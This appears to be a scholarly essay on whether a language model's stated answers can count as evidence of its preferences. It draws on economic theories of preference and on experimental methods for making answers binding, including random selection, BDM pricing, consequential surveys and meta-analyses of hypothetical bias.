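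There is no second setting in which to test the model's answer about the kayak. The model could still have a disposition to choose one, just as a vase can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. But we know what dropping a vase would be and have seen other vases break, whereas nobody has specified what would count as a language model choosing a kayak. It might spend money from an account on one, or pick a story in which it owns one, and it could do one of these but not the other. Until a researcher specifies the circumstances, it is hard to say which disposition the answer is supposed to be evidence of.

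Hausman doubts that a dispositional view differs from his own. He argues that a hypothetical choice is a prediction about what someone would choose, not a choice itself. For example, he has never had to decide between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. Anyone who predicts that he would take the toast assumes he already has a disposition to take it if he believes that both are available. Hausman considers a disposition that depends on belief in this way to be a mental preference.

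Guala replies that beliefs need not be mental either. A hiring committee acts on the letters and interviews in its file, and its rules may forbid it to consider something that every member knows, so what it takes into account can differ from what any member believes. Hausman has since accepted that committees, animals and robots can have preferences of this kind, and that his own account covers only human preferences. This helps anyone who wants to study a model's preferences without first deciding whether it has a mind, but it does not supply the circumstances missing from the kayak example.

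### Preference as a state of mind

In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), Hausman defines preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations. They are comparative because they rank alternatives, subjective because they rank them as the person understands them, and total because they take in everything she considers relevant, including her moral commitments. A person can form a preference on a whim. Her preferences, together with her beliefs and the constraints on her, determine what she chooses.

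Hausman thinks economists need this concept because they constantly refer to preferences between things that nobody gets to choose. A voter cares who wins an election, but she can choose only how to mark her ballot. To predict her vote, an economist has to start from her preference about the winner. If preferences existed only between an agent's own options, she would have no such preference. The same is true of games in which another player makes the last move.

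This argument supports treating the answer to the kayak question as evidence of a preference. The model can't reduce global poverty, but the voter can't settle the election either, and for a mentalist, a preference between two outcomes doesn't require the ability to choose between them. The question is then whether the model has any evaluation of the two outcomes and whether its answer expresses that evaluation. On this view, choices and answers have the same standing as evidence of preference, and either can mislead. Tony's choice of dinner misled the observer, and a polite lie about the restaurant would have misled her too.

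Dietrich and List defend mentalism by arguing that preferences are as real as electrons, which physicists also cannot observe directly. As Guala quotes them, preferences "play the role of motivating the agent's actions", and playing that role is at least part of what makes a state a preference. A computer could have a state that plays this role. But because the role is to motivate action, an internal state that influenced only a model's answers to survey questions would play very little of it.

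Amartya Sen made the classic case for asking. In a lecture published in 1973 he attacked the assumption that behaviour is the only source of information about preferences. It made good sense for the study of animals, he observed, since nobody but Dr Dolittle can talk to them, but economists can talk to people. (Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, had already weighed asking people against making them real offers.)

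Sen also knew that answers need interpreting. In "Rational Fools" (1977), two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy protests, the second asks which he would have taken. He says the smaller one, and the second boy replies that he has no complaint, because that is the one he got. The first boy's answer may be honest, since he would have taken the small apple out of good manners even though he wanted the large one. Sen calls this commitment and thinks it separates what people choose from what is good for them. Hausman disagrees about the label, since manners count towards a total evaluation, but he also denies that preferring something means being better off with it. Even a model's sincere and accurate answers may therefore not show what is good for it.

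### Whether a model can be asked in Sen's sense

A chat model is easier to interview than a person and will answer the same question many times, so it seems to fall on the human side of Sen's contrast. But people's answers are informative for reasons beyond their ability to talk. When Tony says that he prefers Vesuvio, we trust him partly because people who say such things usually go on to eat there. He also learned the word "prefer" among people who could see what he did next. For example, a child who asks for juice and then pushes it away soon hears that she must have wanted something else.

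A language model learned the same sentences by predicting text that people had written. Suppose two models have read the same books and web forums, but only one has an evaluation of global poverty. Both would very likely pick the fall in poverty over the kayak, since that is what most people would write. Because we should expect this answer either way, it is weak evidence that a model has such an evaluation. Post-training adds to the difficulty because it can also shape what a model says about itself. The model might pick less poverty for much the same reason that the boy named the small apple.

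One reply is that people also learn from others how to talk about their preferences, often give the answer that sounds best, and have poor insight into their own motives, yet nobody rejects every survey for these reasons. The training that shapes what a model says about poverty may also shape what it does when it helps run a charity's budget, since the same parameters produce both. If so, its answers would be informative however it came to give them. This is plausible, but it depends on a link between answers and conduct that researchers have to measure in models, whereas we have lifelong experience of when it holds and fails in people. Sen gives economists a good reason to consider answers, but how far to trust them depends on how well the respondent's past answers have matched its conduct.

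A mentalist also has to decide whose state of mind is in question. If an actor playing Joe Biden says that he prefers one tax plan to another, we learn something about Biden, or about the actor's idea of him, but nothing about how the actor votes. If Marks and colleagues are right, the Assistant is a character too, but what it says can cause emails to be sent and programs to run. Its preferences can therefore have effects outside the story, which is another reason to look at the consequences of what the Assistant says.

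### The days without meetings

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the preferences in economic models are generally not states of mind. The argument applies to people as much as to language models. Suppose a woman drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, an economist has to describe the options as coffee on a day without a meeting, tea on a day with one, and so on. But on the first morning the woman just wanted a coffee, and she has no attitude to options as elaborate as these.

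Hausman answers that the ranking is an idealisation, and that an economist can ignore meetings whenever they make no difference to the question. In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma agrees that such idealisations can be useful, but recommends that economists first describe the options in whatever detail captures the choices, and only then ask which states of mind explain the pattern. In *What Preferences Really Are*, Angner goes further and argues that economics can do without an explicit definition of preference. Thoma's advice is appealing for language models because it would let researchers publish the pattern in a model's answers and leave open what inside the network corresponds to it.

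Beck defends the mental reading by showing what this caution gives up. He supposes that an economist sees the coffee drinker only on days without meetings. She drinks coffee every time, so the economist assigns coffee a higher utility than tea. This ranking perfectly summarizes the observed choices, but it is false as a claim about whatever in her produces them, because the same mechanism makes her choose tea when a meeting is coming. A claim about the mechanism also applies to days that nobody has observed, so it can be wrong about those days, but it can also be informative about them.

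The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to models' answers can be read in both ways. They may be an excellent summary of how a model answers one kind of prompt. Calling them value systems, as Mazeika and colleagues do, is a claim about the mechanism, and it has to hold when the model is at work and nobody is asking it to choose between A and B. So far, they have observed the models only when asking for such choices.

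## How economists make an answer binding

Economists met the same problem in the 1930s, when a psychologist asked a woman to choose between collections of hats and shoes that she would not receive. Economists objected, and experimenters began looking for ways to attach real outcomes to answers. By the 1960s they had several methods that work even when the answer is only a word or a number.

### Eight hats and eight pairs of shoes

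Louis Leon Thurstone measured attitudes and mental abilities at the University of Chicago. Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, writes that Henry Schultz, an economist there, suggested that Thurstone use the methods of psychology to find a person's indifference curves. Economists had been drawing such curves since the 1880s, but apparently nobody had tried to find one by experiment. Thurstone ran such an experiment in 1930 and published the results in 1931.

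He started from a bundle such as 8 hats and 8 pairs of shoes. He then described more than 200 other combinations to his subject, in random order, and asked her each time which she preferred. On a graph of hats against shoes, he marked each combination with a plus if she preferred it to the starting bundle and a minus if she didn't. The indifference curve had to run between the pluses and the minuses. No smooth curve separated them perfectly, so he discounted a few anomalous answers and drew the curve that fitted best.

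Thurstone assumed that the satisfaction from a good grows with the logarithm of its quantity, a rule that psychologists already used for sensations. On this assumption each indifference curve has the equation

$$k_1 \log x_1 + k_2 \log x_2 = u$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the quantities of the two goods, $k_1$ and $k_2$ measure how much she cares about each, and $u$ is the same all along the curve. He estimated these weights from her choices between hats and shoes and between hats and overcoats. They predicted her choices between shoes and overcoats quite well. Her answers to one set of questions were therefore a good guide to her answers to another, although she never had to buy or wear anything.

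When Thurstone presented this work to economists in 1932, Mordecai Ezekiel pointed out that people's answers to questionnaires differ from what they do. Four years later, Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen dismissed the experiment in a footnote as irrelevant to a theory of actual choice. W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman made the objection at greater length in 1942. They wrote that for a satisfactory experiment "it is essential that the subject give actual reactions to ...", and that conjectural responses to hypothetical stimuli do not meet this requirement.

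Wallis and Friedman were hardly more hopeful about real stimuli. They imagined a child who chooses between combinations of candy and ice cream and has to eat the one she picks. The experimenter would have to offer her the same combinations day after day, so that she could learn what they were like, and might have to wait between different offers because children enjoy variety. This would produce a single observation. The child's tastes would change long before the experimenter had enough observations to draw a curve. They concluded that a satisfactory experiment of this kind was probably impossible.

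### Bacon, eggs and poker dice

Stephen Rousseas and Albert Hart tried to answer them in 1951 by asking many people a few questions each. They doubted that Thurstone's method would produce valid evidence and suggested that it would put too much strain on the subject. In their experiment, 67 graduate students of sociology each received a card listing three combinations of scrambled eggs and bacon, and ranked them. A month later, Rousseas and Hart repeated the experiment with 54 of these students and 10 new ones. They combined the rankings into a single map of indifference curves. This made sense only if the students had similar tastes, but some who received identical cards ranked the combinations differently.

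According to Rousseas and Hart, each student was obliged to eat all of what he chose. Moscati doubts that anyone ate anything, because Rousseas and Hart describe neither a meal nor the problems of serving one. He thinks the obligation may only have been something for the students to keep in mind while ranking. The rankings would look the same either way, so they can't show whether the students were choosing a breakfast they would eat or only imagining one.

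Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* describes an experiment that used real money to measure the utility of money. Frederick Mosteller, a statistician, and Philip Nogee, a psychology student, ran it at Harvard in 1949. Ten undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard each received a dollar at the start of every session. The experimenters showed them a poker dice hand, such as a pair of sixes with a four, a three and a one, named a prize, and told them the odds of rolling a better hand. A subject could take the bet or decline it. If he took it, he rolled five dice, and he won the prize if he beat the hand and lost 5 cents if he didn't.

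They offered each bet several times and varied the prize until they found the amount at which he accepted half the time. They took this to mean that he was indifferent between betting and declining, an idea that came from Thurstone's work on sensations. Set the utility of declining at 0 and the utility of losing 5 cents at −1. If $p$ is the probability of winning and $M$ is the prize at which the subject is indifferent, then

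$$p\,u(M) - (1-p) = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad u(M) = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

With one chance in six of winning, the prize that leaves a subject indifferent has a utility of 5. A man who valued every cent equally would accept the bet half the time when the prize was 25 cents, and one who needed 40 cents to accept that often would be averse to risk. Mosteller and Nogee found seven such points for each subject, except for one undergraduate whose behaviour was too erratic. They then used the curves through these points to predict each subject's choices in more complicated bets against two hands at once. The predictions were less accurate than they had hoped, but generally in the right direction.

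Savage mentions in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that Mosteller and Nogee secretly arranged for every subject in one of their experiments to come out ahead. Because the subjects didn't know this, they still had a reason to decline bad bets. An outcome can therefore influence a choice only through what the chooser believes about it, as in the case of Tony, who thought his favourite restaurant was closed.

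### Two eggs and a dollar

Savage distinguished three methods for finding out which of two events a person considers more probable. The methods apply just as well to preferences.

The simplest way to find out which of two events a person considers more probable is to ask him. Savage calls this direct interrogation, and he was wary of it. Many people doubt that "more probable to me" has a clear enough meaning for the answers to be useful. Even if it does, Savage wondered what the answers could have to do with a person's behaviour, beyond how he responds to questions. If the state of mind never affects anything else he does, it is irrelevant to a theory of decision. If it does, an experimenter should, at least in principle, be able to test for it in that other behaviour.

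His second method, behavioural interrogation, provides such a test. A man has taken two eggs from his icebox, one brown and one white, and is about to open them. The experimenter asks him to guess which one is good and will pay him a dollar if the egg he names is good. Whatever happens, she will exchange both eggs for two that are certainly good. If he names the brown egg, Savage thinks we can say that he considers it more likely to be good than the white one.

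Without the exchange of eggs, the man might have other reasons for his guess. If he badly needed the white egg for a cake, he might bet against it so that he would at least have a dollar if the cake failed. Once he is sure of two good eggs, only the dollar depends on what he says.

The man can make this choice by saying "brown". He could have said the same word in answer to a direct question, but here it is a choice because the experimenter will pay him according to it. This removes one possible objection to experiments on language models, that a model can never really choose because it only produces text. When software starts whichever job the model names, naming a job can be as much a choice as betting on the brown egg.

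In the third method, which lies between the other two, the experimenter only asks the man what he would do if someone made him the offer. Savage considered this a compromise between economy and rigour for an empirical theory of how people behave. Real offers take time and money, and some would be immoral or illegal. But he also used his theory as a set of standards for checking the consistency of one's own decisions, and for that he thought this method was "just the right one".

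Savage endorses the intermediate method, which asks what someone would do in an imagined situation, for checking one's own decisions. A woman who wants to know whether her plans fit together can imagine many situations, decide what she would do in each, and change her mind where two decisions conflict. She has nothing to gain by misleading herself. A researcher who questions someone else to predict her behaviour can't be sure that she has nothing to gain by misleading the researcher. The question that Mazeika and colleagues put to models is direct interrogation in Savage's terms, while asking a model whether it would divert an imaginary trolley is the intermediate method. In both cases the researcher is trying to learn about another agent, so Savage's endorsement doesn't cover them.

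### A swim, a shower and a beer

Savage also saw that giving a person what he chooses can change his next choice, a difficulty with real offers that no amount of money would remove. In his example, a man on a hot day would like a swim best, then a shower, then a beer. An experimenter offers him all three, and he takes the swim. To learn how he ranks the other two, she then offers him a shower or a beer. But he has already had the swim, so he is now choosing between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer. He may well take the beer, even though he originally preferred the shower.

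The solution Savage gives came from Wallis, who twelve years earlier had doubted that satisfactory experiments were possible. Savage later saw the French economist Maurice Allais use it too. The experimenter asks the man to rank all three options, then draws two at random and gives him whichever he ranked higher. He can submit any of six rankings, and each determines what he gets in each of the three possible draws.

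| Ranking he submits | Draw: swim and shower | Draw: swim and beer | Draw: shower and beer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swim, shower, beer | Swim | Swim | Shower |
| Swim, beer, shower | Swim | Swim | Beer |
| Shower, swim, beer | Shower | Swim | Shower |
| Shower, beer, swim | Shower | Beer | Shower |
| Beer, swim, shower | Swim | Beer | Beer |
| Beer, shower, swim | Shower | Beer | Beer |

The first row shows his true ranking, which gives him the better of the two things drawn in each column. Every other row is worse in at least one column and better in none. If he ranks beer above shower, for example, he gets the same things in the first two draws, but in the third he gets a beer when he would have preferred a shower.

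The argument holds for any number of options. An honest ranking gives the subject the option he prefers from whichever pair is drawn. Any other ranking reverses the order of at least one pair. If that pair is drawn, he gets the option he likes less, and no other draw gives him a better result than the honest ranking would have. Economists call a procedure incentive-compatible when reporting one's true preference is never worse than misreporting it.

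The experimenter learns how the man ranks all three pairs, but has to provide only one swim, shower or beer. A single draw could in principle also bind the answers to every pair of outcomes on Mazeika and colleagues' list. But the list includes an asteroid impact, and the experimenter would have to be able to deliver any outcome the draw might require.

Savage attached two conditions. The man must not regard any of the three draws as virtually impossible, or he would have no reason to take care over that pair. His preferences must also be the same whichever pair is drawn. If the experimenter drew the shower and the beer only on days when the water was cut off, the man might rank beer above shower because he expected the shower not to work, even though he would normally prefer a shower. Savage thought the experimenter could design the draw to rule this out for everyone but the very superstitious.

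### When the draw itself changes the answer

Experimenters now widely use random selection. A subject answers perhaps thirty questions, and the experimenter draws one at random and pays according to the answer. In 1986 the economist Charles Holt pointed out that this method can fail when the options are gambles.

Suppose a man would take a sure $30 over an 80 per cent chance of $40 if that were his only choice. In the experiment, this question has a one in four chance of being drawn to count, and for simplicity he gets nothing if it isn't drawn. If he works out his overall odds, he is choosing between a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $40. Many people who prefer the sure $30 switch to the larger prize when both chances are small, because neither prize is certain. If he is one of them, he would choose the gamble, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that he would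 also choose it if this were the only question.

His preferences violate the independence axiom, which requires that mixing two options with the same chance of some third thing not reverse a person's preference between them. People often violate this axiom, so Holt's objection matters in practice. But the objection assumes that the man combines the chances across questions instead of treating each question on its own.

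In *Incentives in Experiments*, Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018) work out exactly what random selection requires. They assume statewise monotonicity, which means that a person likes one arrangement at least as much as another if it gives her something at least as good under every possible draw. The man with the $30 violates this assumption, since answering "$30" would give him what he prefers if the question counted and make no difference otherwise. With this assumption alone, they prove that paying for one randomly chosen problem is essentially the only incentive-compatible way to pay for several.

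The alternative is to pay for every answer. The risk is that something a person has already received, such as a swim, changes what she wants next. Azrieli and colleagues find that paying for every answer works under a different condition, which they call "no complementarities at the top". Roughly, a person's favourite combination must consist of her favourite option from each question.

Presentation may affect whether people treat each question on its own. *Separated Decisions* tests random selection with a list of related choices. Showing the rows in random order on separate screens made the procedure incentive-compatible again. Subjects then gave more answers that seemed inconsistent with each other. The paper attributes these answers to the subjects' own preferences, since they had no reason to misreport them. Researchers usually separate a language model's decisions even more thoroughly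 by leaving its earlier answers out of each prompt.

### Naming a price

A choice between a mug and $5 shows only whether someone values the mug at more or less than $5. In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a procedure that gets the exact value from one answer. The experimenter gives a woman a mug, asks for the lowest price at which she would sell it, and then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as hers, she sells the mug at the drawn price; otherwise she keeps it.

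Suppose the mug is worth $6 to her. In an ordinary negotiation she might ask for $8 in the hope of getting more, but here the price she names affects only whether she sells, not how much she receives. If she says $8 and the draw is $7, she keeps a mug worth $6 to her when she could have had $7. If she says $4 and the draw is $5, she sells the mug for $1 less than it is worth to her. She avoids both mistakes by saying $6, which is what the mug is worth to her.

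This is a more compact form of random selection. By naming $6, she answers a series of questions (would you rather have the mug or $1, the mug or $2, and so on), and the experimenter draws one and carries out her answer.

The procedure gives her a reason to be honest, but not always much of one. If the price is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $10, asking for $8 costs her on average

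$$\int_6^8 \frac{p-6}{10}\,dp = 0.2$$

or 20 cents. Asking for $7 costs her 5 cents. A subject who can't be bothered to work out whether the mug is worth $6 or $7 to her loses very little by guessing. This is a problem for anyone who treats "incentive-compatible" as a guarantee of accuracy. The term implies that no other answer would serve her better, and leaves open how hard she will try to find the best one.

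Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed in 1987 that the procedure has the same weakness as other uses of random selection when the item for sale is itself a gamble. Someone who violates the independence axiom may do best by naming a price other than what the gamble is worth to her. In a well-known puzzle, people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Holt, Karni and Safra showed that the payment procedures could produce this pattern even in someone who ranks the gambles consistently. Experimenters who pay subjects therefore have to check how the payment rule interacts with the subjects' preferences before calling those preferences inconsistent.

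### Surveys that might change something

An economist who wants to know what a clean river is worth cannot use any of these procedures, because she cannot give one to a randomly chosen respondent. Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argued in a 2007 paper that survey answers about such goods can still be economic choices. They returned to the argument in a 2010 commentary, *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions*, where they describe their purpose as getting economists to think of surveys as a source of "revealed" preference.

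Economists call a question consequential if the respondent believes that her answer may influence a decision she cares about. A question is inconsequential if her answer has no chance of influencing the decision, or if the decision makes no difference to her.

Suppose a town asks residents whether it should build a park, and every household will pay $50 in tax if most of them say yes. Let $\pi$ be the probability, as one resident sees it, that her answer will decide the matter. Her expected gain from saying yes instead of no is

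$$\pi\,[U(\text{park and tax}) - U(\text{neither})].$$

If the park is worth more than $50 to her, this expression is positive for any $\pi$ above zero, and she should say yes. If it is worth less, she should say no. The size of $\pi$ affects how much she stands to gain but not which answer is better. When $\pi$ is exactly zero, the expression is zero, so yes and no are equally good and economic theory doesn't predict which she will say. She may well tell the truth, but it would have to be for some other reason, such as habit or a dislike of lying.

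On this account, the theory applies to a question if the answer has even a tiny chance of influencing the outcome, and doesn't apply if it has none. That distinction seems too sharp for real people. Savage had noticed a similar problem in his example of the eggs. A man offered a penny might not bother to consider his guess carefully, and might guess differently for a dollar. Savage dealt with this by pretending that thinking takes no effort, and admitted that this was far from true in complicated situations. A resident who sees one chance in a million of deciding whether the town gets a park has even less reason to think hard.

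A consequential question can also give the respondent a reason to misreport. If a charity asks whether people would donate to a new nature reserve, someone who wants the reserve should say yes even if she doesn't intend to donate, because her answer may encourage the charity to go ahead and doesn't commit her to giving anything. A shopper asked about a new product has a similar reason to exaggerate her interest, since she can decide later whether to buy it. The park question avoids this problem because a yes makes both the park and the tax more likely.

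Offering more than two options can also lead respondents to choose something other than their favorite. Carson and Groves describe a respondent who likes C best, the existing arrangement A second, and B least. If she comes to think A has less support than she had supposed, she may do best to choose A to keep B from winning. An economist who assumes she chose her favorite will wrongly conclude that she prefers A to C.

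Carson and Groves object to calling all surveys "hypothetical", because the word covers both questions that may affect a decision and questions that can't. Many tests of hypothetical bias compare real payments with answers that could not affect anything. Carson and Groves consider such tests useless for judging surveys that people think will count. In *Consequentiality* (2014), Carson, Groves and List tested their theory in a field experiment where people voted on whether to provide a public good, and the results agreed with the theory's predictions.

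Whether an answer counts as a choice then depends on what the respondent believes. Carson and Groves find it implausible that anyone would pay for a survey if the agency were clearly going to ignore the results. This gives a respondent good reason to think her answer might matter, but it doesn't show that she does. An economist can ask two people the same park question and get a choice from only one of them, because the other doesn't expect the town to count the answers.

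An experimenter also cannot make a question inconsequential just by attaching no consequences to it. Carson and Groves point out that such questions are odd enough to make people wonder what they are for. A subject asked how much she would pay for something, with no money involved, may suspect that people who name high figures will get into a later round where they can earn money. She would then be answering a consequential question about whether to seek a place in that round, instead of the question the experimenter wrote.

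## How far people's hypothetical answers depart from their real choices

In 1995 the economists Ronald Cummings, Glenn Harrison and Elisabet Rutström asked one group of people whether they would buy an electric juicer at a stated price, although none was for sale. They offered a second group the same juicer at the same price for cash. Roughly four in ten of the first group said yes, and roughly one in ten of the second group bought one. Economists have run many similar comparisons, with goods such as baseball cards and irradiated pork, and several teams have pooled the results.

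### The average ratio and the typical ratio

List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, pooled 29 experiments and concluded that people overstate their valuations by a factor of about 3. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2003), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, checked the original papers and found that two of the ratios of hypothetical to real values were above 25. Both came from a study that used an open question for the hypothetical amounts and an auction for the real ones, so the ratios combine the effect of real money with the effect of asking in a different way.

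Murphy and colleagues then collected 83 ratios of stated to actual payments from 28 studies. They included only comparisons that used the same method for both amounts and measured what people would pay in money. The mean ratio was 2.60, close to List and Gallet's figure, but the median was only 1.35. Ten ratios averaging 10.3 pulled up the mean, while the other 73 averaged 1.54. The lowest ratio was 0.76, which means people in that comparison stated less than they actually paid.

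The median shows what usually happens. A government about to spend money based on one survey has reason to worry about the mean as well, because it can't tell in advance whether its survey will resemble the ten extreme cases. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which pools 462 observations from 87 studies, criticises researchers who simply removed such values.

More recent estimates are lower than List and Gallet's. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) pooled 131 studies, and Hu told a university reporter that people said they would spend about twice what they actually spent (Crane, 2018, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*). *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) found an average overstatement of 21 per cent across 115 comparisons for consumer goods alone.

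No single correction factor fits all of these results. Murphy and colleagues found that the ratio of hypothetical to real amounts grew with the hypothetical amount. Their equation predicts almost no bias at a hypothetical amount of $10, but a ratio of 2 at $32.50. Some of this pattern may be arithmetic, since a group that exaggerates will name larger amounts for that reason alone.

The meta-analyses also differ on whether choice questions are more accurate than asking for a price. Murphy and colleagues found less bias in formats where people chose, including answering yes or no to a given price. Schmidt and Bijmolt found about 10 percentage points more bias when researchers inferred a price from choices among several products than when they asked about the price directly. They counted yes-or-no price questions as direct, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But they give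 little support to the idea that the forced-choice format is enough to make answers accurate.

### Rows of trees in Quebec

*Truth in Consequentiality* (Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau, 2012) reports a later experiment that shows in more detail what people do differently when they have to pay. In 2009, 220 people in Quebec City voted yes or no on twelve projects to plant trees on farmland along a stream or a road. The plantings were 300, 600 or 1,000 metres long and one or three rows wide. Each project would cost the voter between C$10 and C$75 if it went ahead.

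One group received C$100 on arrival and then voted. After the vote, the experimenters rolled a twelve-sided die to select one project, then two ten-sided dice to get a number from 0 to 99. If the percentage of yes votes for the project was at least as high as this number, everyone paid and the trees were planted. Voting yes on a project raised only that project's chance of going ahead, so within the experiment nobody could gain by voting against her own preference.

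Another group voted under an equivalent rule that used poker chips. A different group knew its votes would count but didn't know how. The last group received C$50 and voted on the same projects, but its votes could not lead directly to any payment or planting. The experimenters told all participants that policymakers would see the results.

Valuations did not differ significantly among the three groups that might have to pay. For a roadside planting 600 metres long and three rows wide, Vossler and colleagues estimated an average value of C$45.05 in the dice group and C$59.63, or 32 per cent more, in the unpaid group.

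After the vote, the experimenters asked everyone how far public authorities would take their choices into account. In the unpaid group, 25 of the 55 participants answered "weakly" or less. Without these 25, the group's valuations no longer differed significantly from those of the people who might have to pay, as Carson and Groves's account of consequential questions would predict. However, 30 people is a small sample for detecting a difference, and the experimenters did not assign the beliefs at random. People who expect the authorities to listen may also answer surveys more carefully.

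We can also use the published estimates to compare the groups without using money. In the dice group, an extra row of trees was worth about as much as 320 metres of extra length, and a place beside a stream about as much as 250 metres. In the unpaid group, the figures were about 280 and 253 metres. The two groups therefore weighed the features of a planting against each other in much the same way, and differed mainly in how readily they gave up money for any of them.

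These ratios are rough and come from a single experiment about trees. Still, they suggest that hypothetical answers may be a better guide to how people rank things of the same kind than to what they would give up to get them.

### Why people overstate

Economists don't agree on why people's hypothetical answers differ from their real choices. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues review many explanations in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, and several of them could apply to the same answer.

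The simplest explanation is that people who won't have to pay needn't consider whether they can afford the product. Schmidt and Bijmolt reasoned that this should matter little for cheap products, which most people can afford anyway, and more for expensive ones. As they expected, they found a larger bias for products of higher value.

People may also want to look generous, or enjoy feeling generous, when it costs them nothing. If so, we would expect them to exaggerate more about public goods, such as a nature reserve, than about private goods, such as a juicer. List and Gallet found this difference, but in Murphy and colleagues' data it depended on which other variables they included. Murphy and colleagues also found more bias among people who answered in a group, for example in a classroom, where others might be watching. Most of these people were students, so the researchers could not separate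 the effect of the group setting from the effect of being a student. Penn and Hu later found that students were no less reliable than other people. This makes the setting a somewhat more likely explanation, but it doesn't show that people exaggerated to impress others.

A respondent can also answer honestly but be wrong about what she would choose. Haghani and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people in the surveys have used. They also describe the "hot-cold empathy gap", the difficulty people have in predicting what they will want in a different bodily or emotional state, as when someone shops for the week after a large lunch. They suggest testing for it by surveying people straight after a test drive. Schmidt and Bijmolt found the largest bias for specialty goods, which buyers usually have to research before they can judge them. Honest error could explain this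 result, but such goods also tend to be expensive, so price could also explain it.

Some respondents may misreport on purpose. Haghani and colleagues point out that this can lower stated values as well as raise them. A driver who opposes a new toll road may claim he would always take the free route, and a shopper may pretend to care more about price than she does, hoping for a cheaper product. Vossler and colleagues looked for one sign of strategy by asking participants whether they had considered how others might vote. Only one of the 55 people in the unpaid group said this had affected a vote, compared with 13 of the 52 who might have to pay under an unknown rule, so this kind of strategy can hardly explain the unpaid group's higher valuations.

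In experiments where the same people answer first hypothetically and then for real, they may stick to their first answer to avoid looking inconsistent, which would hide the bias. Murphy and colleagues found less bias in such experiments, but Schmidt and Bijmolt found more.

### Warnings, second thoughts and consequences

The most popular remedy is a short warning, known as a cheap talk script, which the researcher reads out or prints before the questions. In it, the researcher explains that people often claim they would pay more than they really would, and asks respondents to answer as if the money were real. Crane reports that Penn and Hu found such warnings reduced the gap between hypothetical and real spending by 41 per cent.

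Individual studies are less consistent. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga's *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice experiments* reviewed 172 articles that printed their scripts. Only twelve had measured whether the script worked. Three found that it did, and four had mixed results.

Two of the three successes are also weaker than they look. In one, people who had read a warning valued features of chicken and beef less than people who hadn't, and the other found the same for apples. As Xhakollari and colleagues describe them, neither study included a group that paid. Lower answers are closer to the truth only if the original answers were too high, and a warning that people exaggerate might lower an accurate answer just as easily. A different study of apples did include real purchases, and its warning significantly lowered valuations for only one feature and did not remove the bias.

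Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, found that warnings work better when the actual bias is larger. This may explain the mixed record, since a script may appear to fail in a study that had little bias to remove. Other remedies are probably affected too. Murphy and colleagues compared corrected and uncorrected answers within nine studies and found that the mean ratio fell from 5.42 to 1.59. The uncorrected ratio was about twice the average for their whole collection, so these studies had unusually large errors to correct.

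Another remedy is to ask people how certain they are and to discount the answers they are unsure of, for example by counting a doubtful yes as a no. Penn and Hu put the average reduction at 99 per cent. However, the researcher has to decide how certain people must be for their answers to count in full. She can find the cut-off that best reproduces real purchases if she has data on them, but researchers usually run surveys because they lack such data. She then has to borrow a cut-off from another study and hope that it fits.

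Researchers can also tell respondents that their answers matter. Penn and Hu found that this reduced the gap between hypothetical and real choices by 95 per cent. In Quebec, however, researchers told every participant that policymakers would see the results, and nearly half of the unpaid group still doubted that the authorities would take much notice. The method depends on respondents believing that their answers matter, and a sentence in the instructions may not convince them.

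### Shocks for money and shocks for mice

Most of this evidence is about buying and donating, whereas researchers often ask language models moral questions. *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall et al., 2012) describes an experiment on a moral choice. Subjects could keep money, but doing so meant painful electric shocks for another person, whom they watched on video. Most of the people who considered the choice only on paper said they would never take the money. When the money was real, and the subjects believed that the shocks were too, almost everyone took some.

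In further tests, FeldmanHall and colleagues gave people more detail about the imagined situation, including what they stood to gain. The more detail people had, the closer their answers came to what others had really done. This suggests that part of the gap arose because the question was vague. People who read a bare description had to imagine the rest, and they seem to have overlooked how tempting the gain would be.

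In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Dries Bostyn and colleagues tested a real version of the trolley problem, the dilemma about diverting a runaway trolley from five people to one. Each participant faced two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. The experimenters told them that in twenty seconds a machine would give the five mice a painful shock, unless they pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. No mouse was actually shocked. Of these participants, 84 per cent pressed the button, while 66 per cent of a separate group, asked only what they would do, said they would press it. The participants had also answered a series of imaginary trolley-style dilemmas, and their answers did not predict who would press the button.

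In the shock experiment, people acted more selfishly than others had said they would. In the mouse experiment, they were more willing to harm one animal to spare five. A researcher could not correct both sets of answers with one rule, the way she might halve stated prices. Assuming that people always describe themselves as kinder than they are would not help either, because it isn't obvious which choice about the mice is kinder.

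### Where hypothetical answers hold up

Sometimes payment makes little difference. In *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2023), Pablo Brañas-Garza and colleagues asked people in Spain and Nigeria to choose between smaller sums soon and larger sums later. Some would receive the money and others would not, but the two groups' answers were mostly the same. Two of the causes of bias are weak here, because such questions give people little to show off about and everyone knows what money is.

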